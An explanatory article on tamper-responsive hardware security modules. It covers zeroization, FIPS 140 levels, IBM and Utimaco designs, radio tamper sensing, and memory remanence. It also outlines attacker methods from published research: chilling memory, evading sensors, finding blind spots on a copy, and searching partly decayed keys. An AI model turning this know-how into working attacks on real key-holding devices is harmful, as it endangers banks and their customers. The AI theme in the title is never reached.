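# Tamper-responsive hardware that erases its secrets, the attacks that outrun it, and what this means for self-destructing AI models

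## What a tamper-responsive device is and what it protects

A tamper-responsive device is an electronic device that monitors its own casing for intrusion and destroys the secrets inside when it detects it. The best-known kind is the hardware security module (HSM), which banks, certificate authorities and cloud providers rely on. An HSM stores cryptographic keys and uses them to encrypt or sign data that other computers send it, without the keys ever leaving the module.

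Suppose a thief steals one of these modules from a bank. The keys inside protect customers' PINs as they travel through the payment network and authenticate the bank's messages, so a readable copy of them is worth far more than the hardware. He takes the module to a workshop with drills, solvents, a microscope and probes fine enough to touch a single track on a circuit board, where he can work undisturbed for ten years. A safe would not stop him, because makers rate safes by how long they hold out, and that delay helps only if somebody arrives before the time is up.

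The bank can still keep its keys secret if the module erases them before the attacker reaches them. He has ten years to plan the first cut, but once a sensor trips, he has only as long as the erasure takes. The time budget is the comparison between the time the device needs to destroy a secret and the time the attacker needs to save it. Waiting doesn't help him either, because a typical module holds its keys in battery-powered memory, and they are lost when the battery runs out.

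### Four terms, and one device that shows them all

*Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1998) describes a secure coprocessor that IBM had just brought to market, a small computer inside a tamper-responsive package that runs code and keeps keys out of its owner's reach. The paper distinguishes four approaches that people blur together when they call such devices "tamper-proof". Tamper evidence means that tampering leaves marks an inspector can see later. Tamper resistance makes tampering slow, difficult or expensive. Tamper detection means that the device senses the intrusion, and tamper response means that it acts on it, usually by zeroization, the deliberate destruction of stored secrets so that nobody can recover them.

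One appliance from the security company Fortanix combines tamper resistance, tamper evidence and tamper response. Its strong, opaque enclosure resists tampering because an attacker has to break through it without seeing what is behind it. Seals on the removable covers provide evidence of tampering. Fortanix tells the officer in charge to inspect them periodically and, if one is broken or missing, to stop using the appliance at once and have it replaced. Dedicated circuitry inside detects tampering and erases every key held in readable form.

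If a thief steals that appliance, its seals don't help, because the bank already knows the box is gone. The enclosure slows him down, but only the erasing circuitry can keep him from getting the keys, and it has to fire. Detection and response are therefore useless without each other. An alarm that triggers no erasure leaves the keys in place, and so does an erasing circuit whose sensor he can bypass.

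Smith and Weingart doubted that any commercially feasible tamper resistance could stop a dedicated attacker by itself, so they interleaved it with detection. The package is hard enough to penetrate that anyone who gets through disturbs a sensor. In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), Staat, Tobisch and colleagues describe the same four functions and note that the response can go as far as physical self-destruction, though devices usually just wipe their keys.

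### Why evidence fails when the holder is the attacker

Staat and colleagues define tamper evidence as keeping tampering from going unnoticed, provided that "an honest party" inspects the device. That condition holds in a guarded computer room, where the officer who checks the seals works for the owner of the keys, so cheap stickers are useful there.

Tamper evidence fails in most of the settings where people want secure coprocessors. Smith and Weingart use the example of an electronic cash wallet that stores a private key and a balance. The person carrying it would gain by raising the balance, so he cannot be relied on to report scratches on the casing. Other possible inspectors are not much better. A customer unpacking a new device rarely has the forensic skill to spot a careful intrusion, and the manufacturer, who has the skill, may not want the liability for passing a device that later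 turns out to have been opened. The parties to a transaction may also be on different continents, with no trusted witness at each other's site.

The two IBM engineers also worried that an attacker could open a device, alter it and reassemble it well enough to fool trained analysts. Staat and colleagues point to a similar real case. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked indicate that the US National Security Agency intercepted equipment in transit and planted back doors that the recipients had almost no chance of noticing.

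An honest inspection can stop people from trusting an altered device from then on, but a thief who has already read the key still knows it.

Zeroization also provides better evidence that a device is intact. If intrusion always destroys a device's private key, then a device that can still sign with that key has not been broken into, and anyone can check the signature from anywhere. *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann et al., 2001) explains that a card whose internal memory chips have been swapped might still run the same software, but can no longer prove its identity. This reasoning also requires that nobody outside the device ever knew the key, so IBM had each card generate its own key pair inside the finished package, as the last step in the factory, and export only the public half.

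### What each kind of memory does without power

Whether a device can erase in time depends heavily on where the secret sits. Three types of memory matter here.

Static RAM stores each bit in a loop of transistors, usually six, that needs power to hold itself in one of two states. An idle static RAM draws so little current that a small battery can sustain it for years. Engineers call this combination battery-backed RAM (BBRAM).

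Dynamic RAM, the main working memory of ordinary computers, stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory hardware has to read and rewrite every cell many times a second, and the bits fade when the rewriting stops. Neither static nor dynamic RAM loses its data the instant the power goes, and cold slows the loss. Smith and Weingart warn that static RAM at low temperature can keep its contents even with its power line shorted to ground.

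Flash, the memory in USB sticks and solid-state drives, stores data as charge trapped behind an insulating layer, where it stays for years without power. This makes flash a bad place for a secret. To destroy the contents, a device must actively erase them a whole sector at a time, which takes much longer than writing to RAM, and an attacker may already have cut the power it needs. Dyer and colleagues conclude that no tamper-responding hardware can guarantee enough power to erase flash, so they assume that anyone willing to wreck the device can read what is stored there.

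The same reasoning counts against overwriting in any type of memory. Smith, Perez and colleagues (1999), in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, found it very difficult to ensure that the device would have enough energy to overwrite its secrets under every tamper scenario. They instead kept the secrets in static RAM, which is erased by removing power. An attacker who disables the device by cutting every power supply therefore also erases the secrets, at least if the memory is warm and otherwise in a state to lose its data.

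### Erasing a short key in place of the data

The data worth protecting is often too large for battery-backed RAM, so the device encrypts it, stores the encrypted version wherever there is room, and keeps only the key in memory that it can erase quickly. Erasing the key destroys the data for practical purposes, because the encrypted version is indistinguishable from noise to anyone without the key.

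Erasing an encryption key is much faster than erasing the data it protects. Overwriting a terabyte of plain data at one gigabyte per second would take about 17 minutes, during which a thief could pull the drive. A modern key is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, and cutting one supply line wipes it from static RAM. The thief still has the encrypted terabyte, but to read it he would have to find the right key among 2^256 possibilities, roughly 10^77. A machine that had tested a billion billion keys every second since the beginning of the universe would have covered less than one part in 10^41 of them.

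The encrypted data can be stored outside the device. Smith and Weingart describe keeping keys in battery-backed RAM and encrypted data in the card's flash, or sending encrypted pages to the disk of a host computer that they assume is hostile. A single master key can protect thousands of other keys in the same way, so a module with little secure memory can serve a large bank.

Encrypting the data so that only the key needs erasing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Data in use must exist in readable form somewhere, so when IBM's card senses tampering it clears its dynamic RAM as well as its battery-backed RAM. The cipher must stay unbroken for as long as the data matter, because a thief can keep the encrypted copy indefinitely and wait for a way to break it. Erasing the keys also locks out the owner. A false alarm, caused for example by shipping the device through a cold warehouse,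 wipes the keys just as a real attack would, so a bank that can't risk losing them keeps a backup of the master key elsewhere and has to protect that too.

### The graded standard

A buyer cannot judge any of this from the outside of a sealed box, so governments have laboratories test the boxes. The reference standard is FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first published in 1994. The current version, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), or FIPS 140-3, keeps the original four rising levels, which are meant to cover everything from low-value office records in a guarded building to data on which lives depend in a completely unprotected place.

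FIPS 140-3 is only a few pages long and leaves the technical requirements to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790:2012. A third edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025), has replaced it, but NIST still cites the 2012 edition on its validation programme page. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a primer for customers who need certification, sets out the physical requirements level by level.

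| Level | Casing | Zeroization on intrusion | Abnormal temperature and voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with a standard protective coating | Not required | Not required |
| 2 | Opaque, with tamper evidence | Not required | Not required |
| 3 | Strong or hard enclosure that resists probing through openings | Required when someone opens a removable cover or door | Either active protection or laboratory testing |
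| 4 | As Level 3 | Required for intrusion anywhere in the enclosure | Active protection required, also against deliberately induced faults |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most to a thief. A Level 3 module must react when he opens the lid, but it need not detect him cutting through a side wall. Staat and colleagues compare two products. The Level 3 module behind Amazon's key management service has a hard metal case with a removable cover and a switch that triggers the erasure of its keys. IBM's 4767 card, at Level 4, has voltage and temperature sensors and is wrapped in a mesh of fine conductors that signals intrusion if any of them break or short.

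The last column of the table matters because heat, cold and abnormal voltages can defeat the erasure. "Active protection" means circuits that detect conditions outside the normal operating range and shut the module down or wipe it. "Testing" means that a laboratory pushes the module beyond that range and checks that its security survives. A Level 3 module may therefore contain no temperature sensor. This is still stricter than the previous version, FIPS 140-2, which required neither at Level 3. Under the first version, even a Level 4 device could rely on testing, but Smith and colleagues thought exhaustive testing impractical for anything with more than one complex component, so they built in sensors instead.

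A Level 4 certificate is also a more limited claim than it sounds. Smith and colleagues took the first device through validation at that level, and their hardest question was how large a hole someone could make in the package without setting off the sensors. Because a laboratory cannot test a claim that no hole would go undetected, they, the laboratory and NIST eventually agreed on a specification of the state of the art in penetration technology, which the design had to meet. Drilling and cutting tools have had more than 25 years to improve since then. NIST describes the goal as making any attack cost more than the attacker could gain, and warns that conformance alone does not make a module secure.

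Certificates also lag well behind the standard. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* scheduled all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to a historical list in September 2026, but allowed agencies to keep using those modules in existing systems. In July 2026 FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, counted 285 modules under review for the new version and another 234 still in laboratory testing. Much of the hardware now in service therefore met the older rules.

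### From piracy protection to bank hardware

The idea of a computer that wipes itself came from efforts to prevent software piracy. In the 1980s, IBM researchers started ABYSS, a project that used tamper-responsive hardware to stop people from copying programs, and in 1987 Weingart published the physical design of a version called microABYSS. A second prototype, Citadel, became the basis for Bennet Yee's influential study of other uses for a trusted computer in untrusted hands. IBM then turned the work into products, first a cryptographic unit called the 4755 and then, in August 1997, the 4758, a plug-in card with a general-purpose processor that outside developers could program. The 4758 earned the first Level 4 certificate, and IBM supplied it with software whose uses included banking. Payment terminals apply the same principle at a much lower price. They sit on shop counters, within reach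 of customers and staff, and Staat and colleagues cite attacks in which criminals altered PIN-entry devices to copy card data and PINs.

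## How a secure coprocessor detects intrusion and erases its keys

Makers of tamper-responsive hardware rarely explain how it works, and Staat and colleagues note that many still rely partly on keeping the design secret. The engineers of the IBM 4758, however, published descriptions of its package, sensors and erasing circuit, so an outsider can follow the sequence from the first disturbance to the erasure of the key.

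### From a lid switch to a wrapped card

The security modules that came before the 4758 were microprocessors in strong metal boxes. Opening the lid cut the power, which erased the keys. *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, a 2001 University of Cambridge web page, describes the attacks and defenses that followed. Attackers could drill through the lid, so makers added light and tilt sensors. Later, makers filled the box with epoxy resin and relied on someone noticing the damage. But a person posing as a maintenance engineer could scrape off the resin and tap the processor's data lines in a few minutes alone with the module.

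Resin alone slowed an attacker but did not trigger a response. IBM wound thin nichrome wire around its microABYSS prototype before adding the resin. Cutting into the resin broke the wire, and the device erased its keys.

The 4758 uses a flexible urethane sheet instead of the wire. Four overlapping zig-zag conductors run through the sheet, and a monitoring circuit checks their electrical properties. The circuit treats a break, a short circuit, a change in conductivity or contact between layers as an intrusion. Smith and Weingart write that they used several layers because an attacker then has to repeat, at each one, work that will probably fail, while the layers he has already passed may still be live around his tool. If he had one chance in ten of getting through each layer, and the four attempts were independent, he would succeed with one card in 10,000 and wipe the rest.

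The conductors are nonmetallic and closely resemble the material around them, which makes them hard to find. The factory pours a chemically similar potting compound over the wrapped card, so anything that removes the potting will almost certainly damage the conductors too. If the conductors were metal wires, an attacker could dissolve the potting and leave them intact.

Connections are a weak point in any sealed package because an ordinary socket needs a hole. IBM's assemblers folded the sensing membrane round the card like gift wrap and brought a thin flexible cable out between the folds. Weingart's *The IBM 4758 Secure Cryptographic Coprocessor Hardware Architecture and Physical Security* shows the layers from the inside out: the circuit board, an inner cover, the sensing membrane, the potting and a metal shield. The shield keeps out electrical interference and muffles the processor's radio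 signals, which an eavesdropper might use to work out what it is calculating.

The wrapping also holds heat in. *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* describes this as a drawback of the sealed package because it limits how fast the parts inside can run. Manufacturing was also difficult. Weingart says that older designs either did not meet FIPS 140-1 Level 4 or could not go into production, so the team needed a new membrane and new circuitry to monitor it.

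### Grounding the memory's supply

When the monitoring circuit detects an intrusion, it switches the power connection of the battery-backed key memory to ground, which engineers call "crowbarring" the supply. This immediately drains the charge held in the wiring and components on the supply line. Disconnecting the battery would be slower, because an idle static RAM draws so little current that the leftover charge can keep it powered for a while.

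Power can also reach the memory chip through its data, address and control lines, which run to neighbouring chips. If one of those chips holds a line at a high voltage, a little current can leak into the memory and preserve its contents. The 4758 therefore forces all these lines into a high-impedance state, which effectively disconnects them, at the same moment as it grounds the supply. It also holds the rest of the card in reset so that nothing else can run.

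The card's main processor takes no part in detecting an intrusion or erasing the keys. A program that overwrote the keys would need power, a clock and a working processor, and an attacker can interfere with all three. The main processor is also off when the card is unplugged, for example after a theft. The detection and response circuitry runs from the same battery as the key memory, so it works with or without outside power. *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* calls a software response too slow and unreliable.

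Other makers do overwrite the memory. According to the security policy for the CryptoServer CSe, a module from the German HSM manufacturer Utimaco, reproduced in the certification database sec-certs, someone can trigger an erase by hand by shorting two pins on the card. The module then overwrites its key memory five times, alternating between all zeros and all ones. Overwriting leaves little of the old data, whereas IBM's short circuit works only if memory loses its contents without power.

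### Sensors that protect the erase

Static RAM normally loses its data without power, and cold is the best-known exception. According to the University of Cambridge page, memory below −20 °C can keep its data for many minutes, long enough for an attacker to get through the outer layers. Ionizing radiation, such as X-rays, can also make static RAM retain its data. An attacker who chilled or irradiated the card first could set off every sensor in the membrane and still find the keys. The 4758 therefore has a temperature sensor and a radiation sensor, each of which triggers the erasure by itself, before the memory can retain its data without power.

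A third exception builds up slowly. A memory cell that holds the same bit for a very long time can keep a permanent imprint of it, which an attacker may be able to read after the power is gone. Sensors can't help because nothing unusual happens at any particular moment. The 4758's software therefore periodically inverts the stored data, so that each cell spends some time holding a 1 and some holding a 0.

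Other sensors protect the card against an attacker who tries to make it malfunction by feeding it the wrong voltage or heating it. The supply voltage drops to zero whenever someone switches off the host computer, so the card can't treat low voltage as an attack. Weingart's slides show an operating range and a damage range for both voltage and temperature. The card goes into reset and waits when either reading leaves its operating range, and erases its keys when either leaves its damage range.

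| Condition | The card only warns or waits in reset | The card erases its keys |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing membrane | – | Break, short, changed conductivity or contact between layers |
| Supply voltage | Below the processor's operating level | Above the upper limit for correct operation |
| High temperature | Between the operating limit and the storage limit | Above the storage limit |
| Low temperature | – | Below a preset level |
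| Battery | Low: warning | Failure |
| Ionizing radiation | – | Significant amount |

Missing or extra clock pulses can make a processor skip an instruction, such as the one that checks a password, so the card generates its own clock signals instead of relying on the host's.

The battery row is the least obvious. A dead battery would erase the key memory anyway if the card had no other power, but a card plugged into a running computer could keep working without one. It would then have no protection once somebody unplugged it. Treating battery failure as tampering means the card never holds keys it could not defend while unplugged.

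### The time budget

These parts add up to a race with four measurable times. Start the clock at the first disturbance that a sensor could register.

- t_detect is the time until the monitoring circuit raises the alarm.
- t_act is the time that the circuit then takes to ground the memory's supply or overwrite the keys.
- t_fade is the time for which the memory still holds readable data after that, which is its data remanence.
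- t_save is the time that the attacker needs, from the same starting point, to read the memory or to put it in a state where it will keep its data.

The secret is safe if

t_detect + t_act + t_fade < t_save.

The only figure Utimaco publishes for the CryptoServer CSe is an upper limit of 4 milliseconds for zeroization after the module detects tampering, which covers t_act. A tool moving at one centimetre per second advances 0.04 millimetres in that time, so drilling quickly after the alarm will not work. An attacker does better to target the terms of the inequality one at a time.

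The attacker can lengthen t_detect by disturbing the sensor too little to trigger the circuit, or by working where the sensor doesn't reach. If the alarm never triggers, the sum on the left has no limit and the speed of the erasing circuit is irrelevant. He can lengthen t_act by cutting off the erasing circuit's power or, in designs that need one, its clock signal. IBM chose a response that needs very little of either.

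An attacker gains the most by lengthening the remanence time, t_fade. If cold let a memory keep its data for five minutes, t_fade would be 75,000 times as long as a 4-millisecond erasure, and no improvement in the circuit could make up for it. The temperature sensor counters this by raising the alarm early. Cold has to get through the shield and the potting before it reaches the memory, so the sensor should trip while the memory is still warm enough to lose its data quickly.

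The attacker can also shorten t_save by practising on an identical card, which anyone can buy. He may only need to maintain the memory's supply voltage during that time, since he can then read the keys later.

A thief can work for as long as he likes before the sensors register a disturbance, so their placement matters. If the only sensor were a switch on the lid, he could spend a month drilling in from the side and get very close to the memory chip without triggering it. A membrane that encloses the whole circuit board detects him much earlier, and the inner cover underneath adds to the work he has to do after that. This is the practical value of combining resistance with detection, as Smith and Weingart did. A hard layer adds to t_save only if it is inside the sensors, because the thief has plenty of time before they detect him.

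### What a false alarm costs

A designer could shorten t_detect by making the sensors more sensitive, but they would then react to harmless events more often. Smith and Weingart mention that cold storage and a bungled battery change set off the 4758. They consider such accidents arguably inevitable, because a device can't wait to see whether an intrusion succeeds before it responds.

IBM had deliberately added to this risk by shipping each card with its secret key already inside, so the card had to stay within its safe temperature range all the way to the customer. If the customer had set the key on arrival, a cold lorry would have done no harm, but anyone who handled the card on the way could have altered it first. IBM accepted losing some cards to prevent that tampering.

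A bank can restore its keys from a backup, but the backup does not restore the erased card. IBM wanted to save hardware whenever possible, and a card that erased its memory because it got too cold might otherwise be in perfect condition. But a card that an attacker has altered and closed up again also has an empty memory, and Smith and Weingart conclude that nobody can reliably tell the two apart. A skilled attacker can see and copy every part of an honest card except its secret, and the erased card no longer has that secret.

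The designers devised a compromise for reviving a card that had erased its secrets. A component inside the card held an identifying value that survived the erasure, and a trusted authority could use it to recognise the card and return it to service. Because an attacker could extract that value by taking a card apart, revival wiped any remaining secrets and left the card without a certified key. The authority then had to issue a new certificate, which could warn everyone who relied on the card that it had once lost its secrets. The product's support team decided not to offer the procedure after weighing how hard it was to tell good cards from bad and how much damage a mistake could do.

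An owner therefore loses the device as well as the keys when an alarm is false, so false alarms must be extremely rare. A monitor that makes four measurements a second makes about 126 million a year. If one in a billion produced a false alarm, about 12% of devices would wipe themselves every year. Designers have to set thresholds wide enough to prevent this, and an attacker can work within that range without setting off the alarm.

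### Measuring on a battery

Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, argue that the battery makes this problem worse. They grant that battery-backed monitoring detects an intrusion and responds instantly. But the monitor has to run on very little power, which they say "contradicts a tamper-sensitive measurement". Batteries also add weight, limit how long a device can be stored and complicate shipping.

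A battery that stores 1,000 milliamp-hours and has to last five years can supply only about 23 millionths of an ampere on average. That current has to keep the memory alive and run the membrane monitor and the temperature, voltage and radiation sensors. Weingart's slides list doing everything "on a battery budget" among the requirements for the 4758. Measuring a very small change in a conductor takes a steady current or a precise amplifier, and both use power. The designer can save power by measuring less precisely, which leaves small changes unnoticed, or by measuring less often, which lengthens t_detect.

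The objection is physically sound, but it doesn't show that an attacker can exploit the coarseness in practice. In 2021, Staat and colleagues knew of no public attack that had succeeded against a state-of-the-art HSM in the field. That is weak reassurance, because makers publish few details and a criminal who had found a method would have good reason to keep it secret. Obermaier and Immler want researchers to move towards battery-free enclosures, in which the device derives its key from the physical structure of an intact cover.

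Manufacturers have mostly stayed with batteries. IBM's 4770, a successor to the 4758, was certified to Level 4 of FIPS 140-2 (IBM 2023). Utimaco's CryptoServer CSe has an inner metal housing, a foil that acts as the sensor, potting and an outer metal housing. It erases its secrets if the temperature goes below −10 °C or above 60 °C, or if the battery is low or missing, and it keeps monitoring without outside power. According to the Cambridge page, static RAM can hold its data for many minutes at −20 °C, 10 degrees below the module's lower limit. The module regularly inverts its stored secrets, as IBM's did. Utimaco's policy also claims that the foil detects "all physical and chemical attacks", which no laboratory could confirm.

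How much a device senses is partly a commercial choice. IBM sold a Model 13 of the 4758, the same basic device with weaker tamper detection, and it received a Level 3 certificate. Utimaco has a similar pair. The CryptoServer Se Gen2, whose policy is also in sec-certs, has the same temperature limits, voltage sensors and 4 millisecond limit, but its cover is described as a metal heat sink and hard resin, with no mention of foil. According to the policy, anyone who tries to dig through the resin will very probably tear components off the board, and the owner must inspect the module for damage at intervals between a week and a year. Both products have the fast erasing circuit, but against a drill the Se Gen2 depends on the resin and an honest inspector, since an intrusion that changes neither temperature nor voltage may never start the erasure.

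### Sensing with radio waves

A membrane suits a card that fits in the hand, but it is hard to wrap a whole server in one because the server needs cooling air and somebody has to open it for repairs. Staat and colleagues tried a different sensor, which they call Anti-Tamper Radio. Two antennas sit inside a metal case. One transmits at frequencies from 2 to 9 gigahertz, and the other picks up the waves after they have bounced around the interior. Every object inside affects the received signal, so its strength at each frequency forms a fingerprint of the case and its contents.

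The system records a reference fingerprint while the machine is in trusted hands and compares every later reading with it. If *a* is the signal strength at one frequency in the reference and *b* is the strength now, the difference is (*a* − *b*)² / (*a*² + *b*²). This is 0 when nothing has changed and close to 1 when the two are very different. Halving the signal always gives 0.2, so frequencies with weak signals count as much as those with strong ones. The system averages the differences over all frequencies and raises an alarm when the average crosses a threshold.

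To test it, the team drilled a grid of holes in the lids of two cases and had a robot push metal needles through them. In an empty metal box, the system detected needles as thin as 0.1 millimetres once they were 16 millimetres deep. A harder test used a working server with its fans running and its processors alternating between idle and full load for ten days. The team discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most during normal operation and set the detection threshold so that no normal reading would count as tampering. With 1-millimetre needles pushed 40 millimetres into the case, a professional laboratory instrument detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Radio chips costing less than five dollars detected it at 90 to 108.

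Those rates are less impressive than they look. The server's lid had 170 holes that a needle could pass through, but the researchers excluded about 50 of them because the antennas covered that part of the case poorly. Out of all 170 holes, the laboratory instrument detected a needle in about two-thirds. More antennas might cover the rest. There were no false alarms because of how the team chose the threshold, and the trial lasted only ten days. A device that averaged one false alarm a month would have about a 70% chance of getting through ten days without one.

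The radio is also slow. One reading took about 250 milliseconds with the laboratory instrument and about 700 with the cheap chips. If such a sensor triggered a 4-millisecond erasure, sensing would take up at least 98% of the time before the memory began to fade. The prototype also averages ten readings, so a decision based only on new readings would take about 2.5 or 7 seconds. The experiment did not measure this delay, because the robot and the radio took turns and the needle stayed still during each reading. Staat and colleagues had not tried to optimise the speed and expected more engineering to improve it.

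Anti-Tamper Radio also needs a battery because its monitor has to run all the time. The system must treat even a brief loss of power as tampering, because somebody could have altered the monitor while it was off. Its advantage over a membrane is that an owner can fit it to an existing machine, open the case for maintenance and then record a new reference.

In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues worked on three remaining problems: fans, the very wide radio band and an attacker who transmits his own signals. They put a panel of 64 small reflectors inside a desktop computer. The system can switch each reflector between two settings to change how radio waves travel through the case. They then inserted a needle 0.3 millimetres thick to a depth of 20 millimetres at 250 positions.

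With 7 gigahertz of bandwidth, the system detected every needle, but a signal that wide may interfere with licensed radio services. With 20 megahertz, it missed 77% of the needles, even at one of the better frequencies. Choosing the reflector settings well recovered part of the loss. The best settings made the received signal as weak as possible, because many waves then cancel each other almost exactly and a slight disturbance disrupts the cancellation.

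A running fan moves constantly, so a threshold that suits a machine at rest is wrong during use. The team measured the fan's effect in the narrow band, first with random reflector settings and then with settings tuned to suppress it.

| Reflector settings | Threshold set with fan | Fan during test | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | Off | On | 83% | 7% |
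| Random | On | On | 0% | 77% |
| Tuned | Off | On | 2.4% | 20% |
| Tuned | On | On | 0% | 23% |

The second and third rows show the tradeoff between false alarms and missed intrusions. With the tight threshold, the running fan would trigger a wipe almost immediately, while with the loose one the system misses three out of four needles. Tuning the reflectors removes most of the fan's effect, but at several readings a second, even the 2.4% false-alarm rate in the fourth row would destroy a real device's keys within minutes.

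The panel also helps against an attacker who has built an exact copy of the machine. He could use the copy to measure how his needle changes the signal, then transmit a correction that hides the change. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues calculated that such a correction would bring the readings back towards normal and probably prevent the alarm. If the panel changes to a secret random setting, the attacker no longer knows which correction to send. At the frequencies where the panel had the most influence, he then escaped detection in fewer than 10% of cases.

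The tuned system still misses 23% of needles, but an attacker can have a better chance than that of going undetected. In the server experiment, some needle positions were consistently easier to detect than others over the ten days. An attacker with a copy of the machine can therefore look for a blind spot on the copy, where a failed attempt has no consequences, and then use it on the real machine.

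## Memory that keeps its data after the power is cut

Even if a sensor trips at once and the circuit grounds the memory's supply within 4 milliseconds, the key stays readable until the memory cells lose their charge. That takes from a few milliseconds to several minutes, depending on the chip and its temperature. This delay is t_fade, the remanence term in the time budget.

### Why bits fade gradually

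A static RAM cell contains two inverters, small circuits that each output the opposite of their input, wired in a loop. One side of the loop sits at the supply voltage and the other near zero, and the bit depends on which side is high. The high side holds a tiny amount of charge. While the power is on, a transistor replaces whatever leaks away. Without power, the charge drains through transistors that don't fully block current even when switched off.

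Hoque, Halseide and colleagues, in *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, estimate how long this takes as

t ≈ C · ΔV / I_leak,

where C is the capacitance of the high side, ΔV is the voltage it can lose before the bit becomes unreadable, and I_leak is the leakage current. Electrons cross a switched-off transistor only if heat gives them enough energy, so the leakage falls exponentially as the chip cools and the retention time grows to match. The team stored a picture in the memory of a small microcontroller to test this. At room temperature it began to break up 14 milliseconds after the power went and had vanished after 45. At −25 °C it was still almost perfect after 600.

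When the power returns, the loop amplifies any remaining voltage difference between its two sides. If enough is left, the bit comes back intact. Otherwise the cell settles into a value, usually the same one every time, that depends on small manufacturing differences between its transistors. Cells leak at different rates, so a memory loses its data gradually. In the microcontroller, cells lasted 24 milliseconds on average at room temperature, with a range from 12 to more than 30.

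Dynamic RAM fades for a similar reason, but its capacitors store more charge. It is usually refreshed every 32 or 64 milliseconds, which is often enough for the leakiest cells. Most cells hold their data for much longer (*Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation*, 2023). Once refreshing stops, each cell drifts to its ground state, which is 0 or 1 depending on how it is wired.

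### Eight chips and the −20 °C rule

The −20 °C threshold in many temperature sensors dates from work on static RAM in the 1980s. In *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM*, Skorobogatov (2002) checked whether it still applied. He tested eight types of chip made between 1987 and 2000. He filled each with all 0s or all 1s, removed the power for a set time, and counted the bits that survived, once with the supply pin connected to ground and once with it left unconnected, or "floating". These are his results at 24 °C.

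| Chip | Idle current (nanoamps) | Retention, pin grounded | Retention, pin floating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba TC5564 | 1 | 3,519 ms | 13,100 ms |
| Dallas DS2064 | 2 | 2,316 ms | 12,200 ms |
| Samsung K6T0808 | 9 | 1,366 ms | 4,611 ms |
| NEC D4364C, low-power version | 319 | 65 ms | 206 ms |
| Hyundai HY6264 | 357 | 34 ms | 67 ms |
| Hyundai HY62256 | 384 | 65 ms | 206 ms |
| GoldStar GM76C88 | 1,375 | 20 ms | 63 ms |
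| NEC D4364C | 1,697 | 12 ms | 37 ms |

Grounding the supply pin shortened the retention time by a factor of two to five, which supports IBM's decision to ground the supply instead of just disconnecting the battery. Even with grounding, data in the quickest chip took three times as long to fade as Utimaco allows for its whole erasure, and data in the slowest took almost 900 times as long.

The chips that drew the least current kept their data longest, because low leakage causes both. In a battery-powered module, a memory that draws one nanoamp barely drains the battery, but it holds the key for seconds after an alarm cuts the power.

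Skorobogatov's tests contradicted the −20 °C rule. Several chips held data for dangerously long at higher temperatures, while others had to be cooled to −50 °C or below to keep 80% of it for a minute. He also writes that some chips kept data for a minute at room temperature, which is hard to reconcile with his table, where the longest time is about 13 seconds.

A temperature sensor therefore protects a key only if its threshold is above the temperature at which data in that particular memory chip starts to fade slowly. The designer can't look this temperature up, because chip makers don't control retention time in production and variants of the same part differ. Skorobogatov advised testing samples before use, then measuring the idle current of other chips in the batch as a cheap check. A sensor also doesn't help if the chip holds data for three seconds without power in a warm room.

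Skorobogatov later found a much faster way to empty the cells. In *Hardware Security Implications of Reliability, Remanence, and Recovery in Embedded Memory* (2018), he tested microcontrollers whose static RAM kept its data for between about 8 milliseconds and more than half a second at room temperature, and in one type for minutes at −30 °C. Instead of letting the supply voltage fall to zero, he drove it below zero for 5 microseconds, which wiped every chip he tried, and cold did not weaken the effect. The negative voltage opens a path through a diode that is a by-product of how each inverter is made, so the charge no longer has to leak out slowly.

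The negative pulse needs a circuit that can still produce it after the alarm, and Skorobogatov tested it only on older chips with large transistors. The pulse can also help an attacker. Some microcontrollers keep their program and data in flash or a related permanent memory, and a setting called a security fuse blocks outsiders from reading them. When ordered to erase itself, the chip clears the contents and then resets the fuse. In three such microcontrollers, a large enough pulse just before the erase preserved the main memory's contents, but the fuse still reset, so the contents could be read.

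### How much of a key has to be wrong

An attacker can often work with a damaged key. Suppose he reads a 128-bit key from a fading memory and 13 of the bits are wrong. If he knows how many errors there are but not where, he has to try every way of choosing 13 positions out of 128:

128! / (115! · 13!) ≈ 2.1 × 10^17 ≈ 2^58.

In a 2002 report, Skorobogatov considered an attacker with 10,000 computers that each test a billion keys per second. Together they could test about 2^58 keys in six hours. If 25 bits of a recovered 128-bit key are wrong and the attacker doesn't know which, there are about 2^88 candidates. He estimated that searching them would take more than a million years even with 100 times as much computing power, although his own rates imply about 8,000 years. He concluded that a 128-bit key counts as destroyed once at least 20% of its bits are wrong.

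A longer key makes the attacker's search much harder. If 10% of the bits in a 256-bit key are wrong, about 2^118 candidates remain, far more than for a 128-bit key with 20% of its bits wrong.

The 20% rule assumes that an error is equally likely in any position and that the attacker has no other information about the key. Decay in a known direction violates the first assumption. Suppose cells can only decay from 1 to 0 and the key contained 64 ones. If 25 of them have decayed, the attacker reads 39 ones and 89 zeros. Every 1 must be correct, so all 25 errors are among the 89 zeros. This leaves about 2^73 candidates, which the larger of Skorobogatov's attackers could search in a little over three months. With 13 errors, knowing the direction of decay reduces the number of candidates from 2^58 to about 2^47.

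Dynamic RAM behaves almost exactly like this, because its cells decay to a ground state. The cells in a block of static RAM share no ground state, but an attacker who holds the chip could power it up after the data has gone and record the value each cell settles into. If a bit read while the memory was fading differs from that value, it must be genuine. Hoque and colleagues did not try to recover a key this way, but they found that the cells' behaviour was 97% to 98% correlated between two sets of measurements six months apart, so a map of these values would probably stay accurate.

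### Cold boot attacks on ordinary computers

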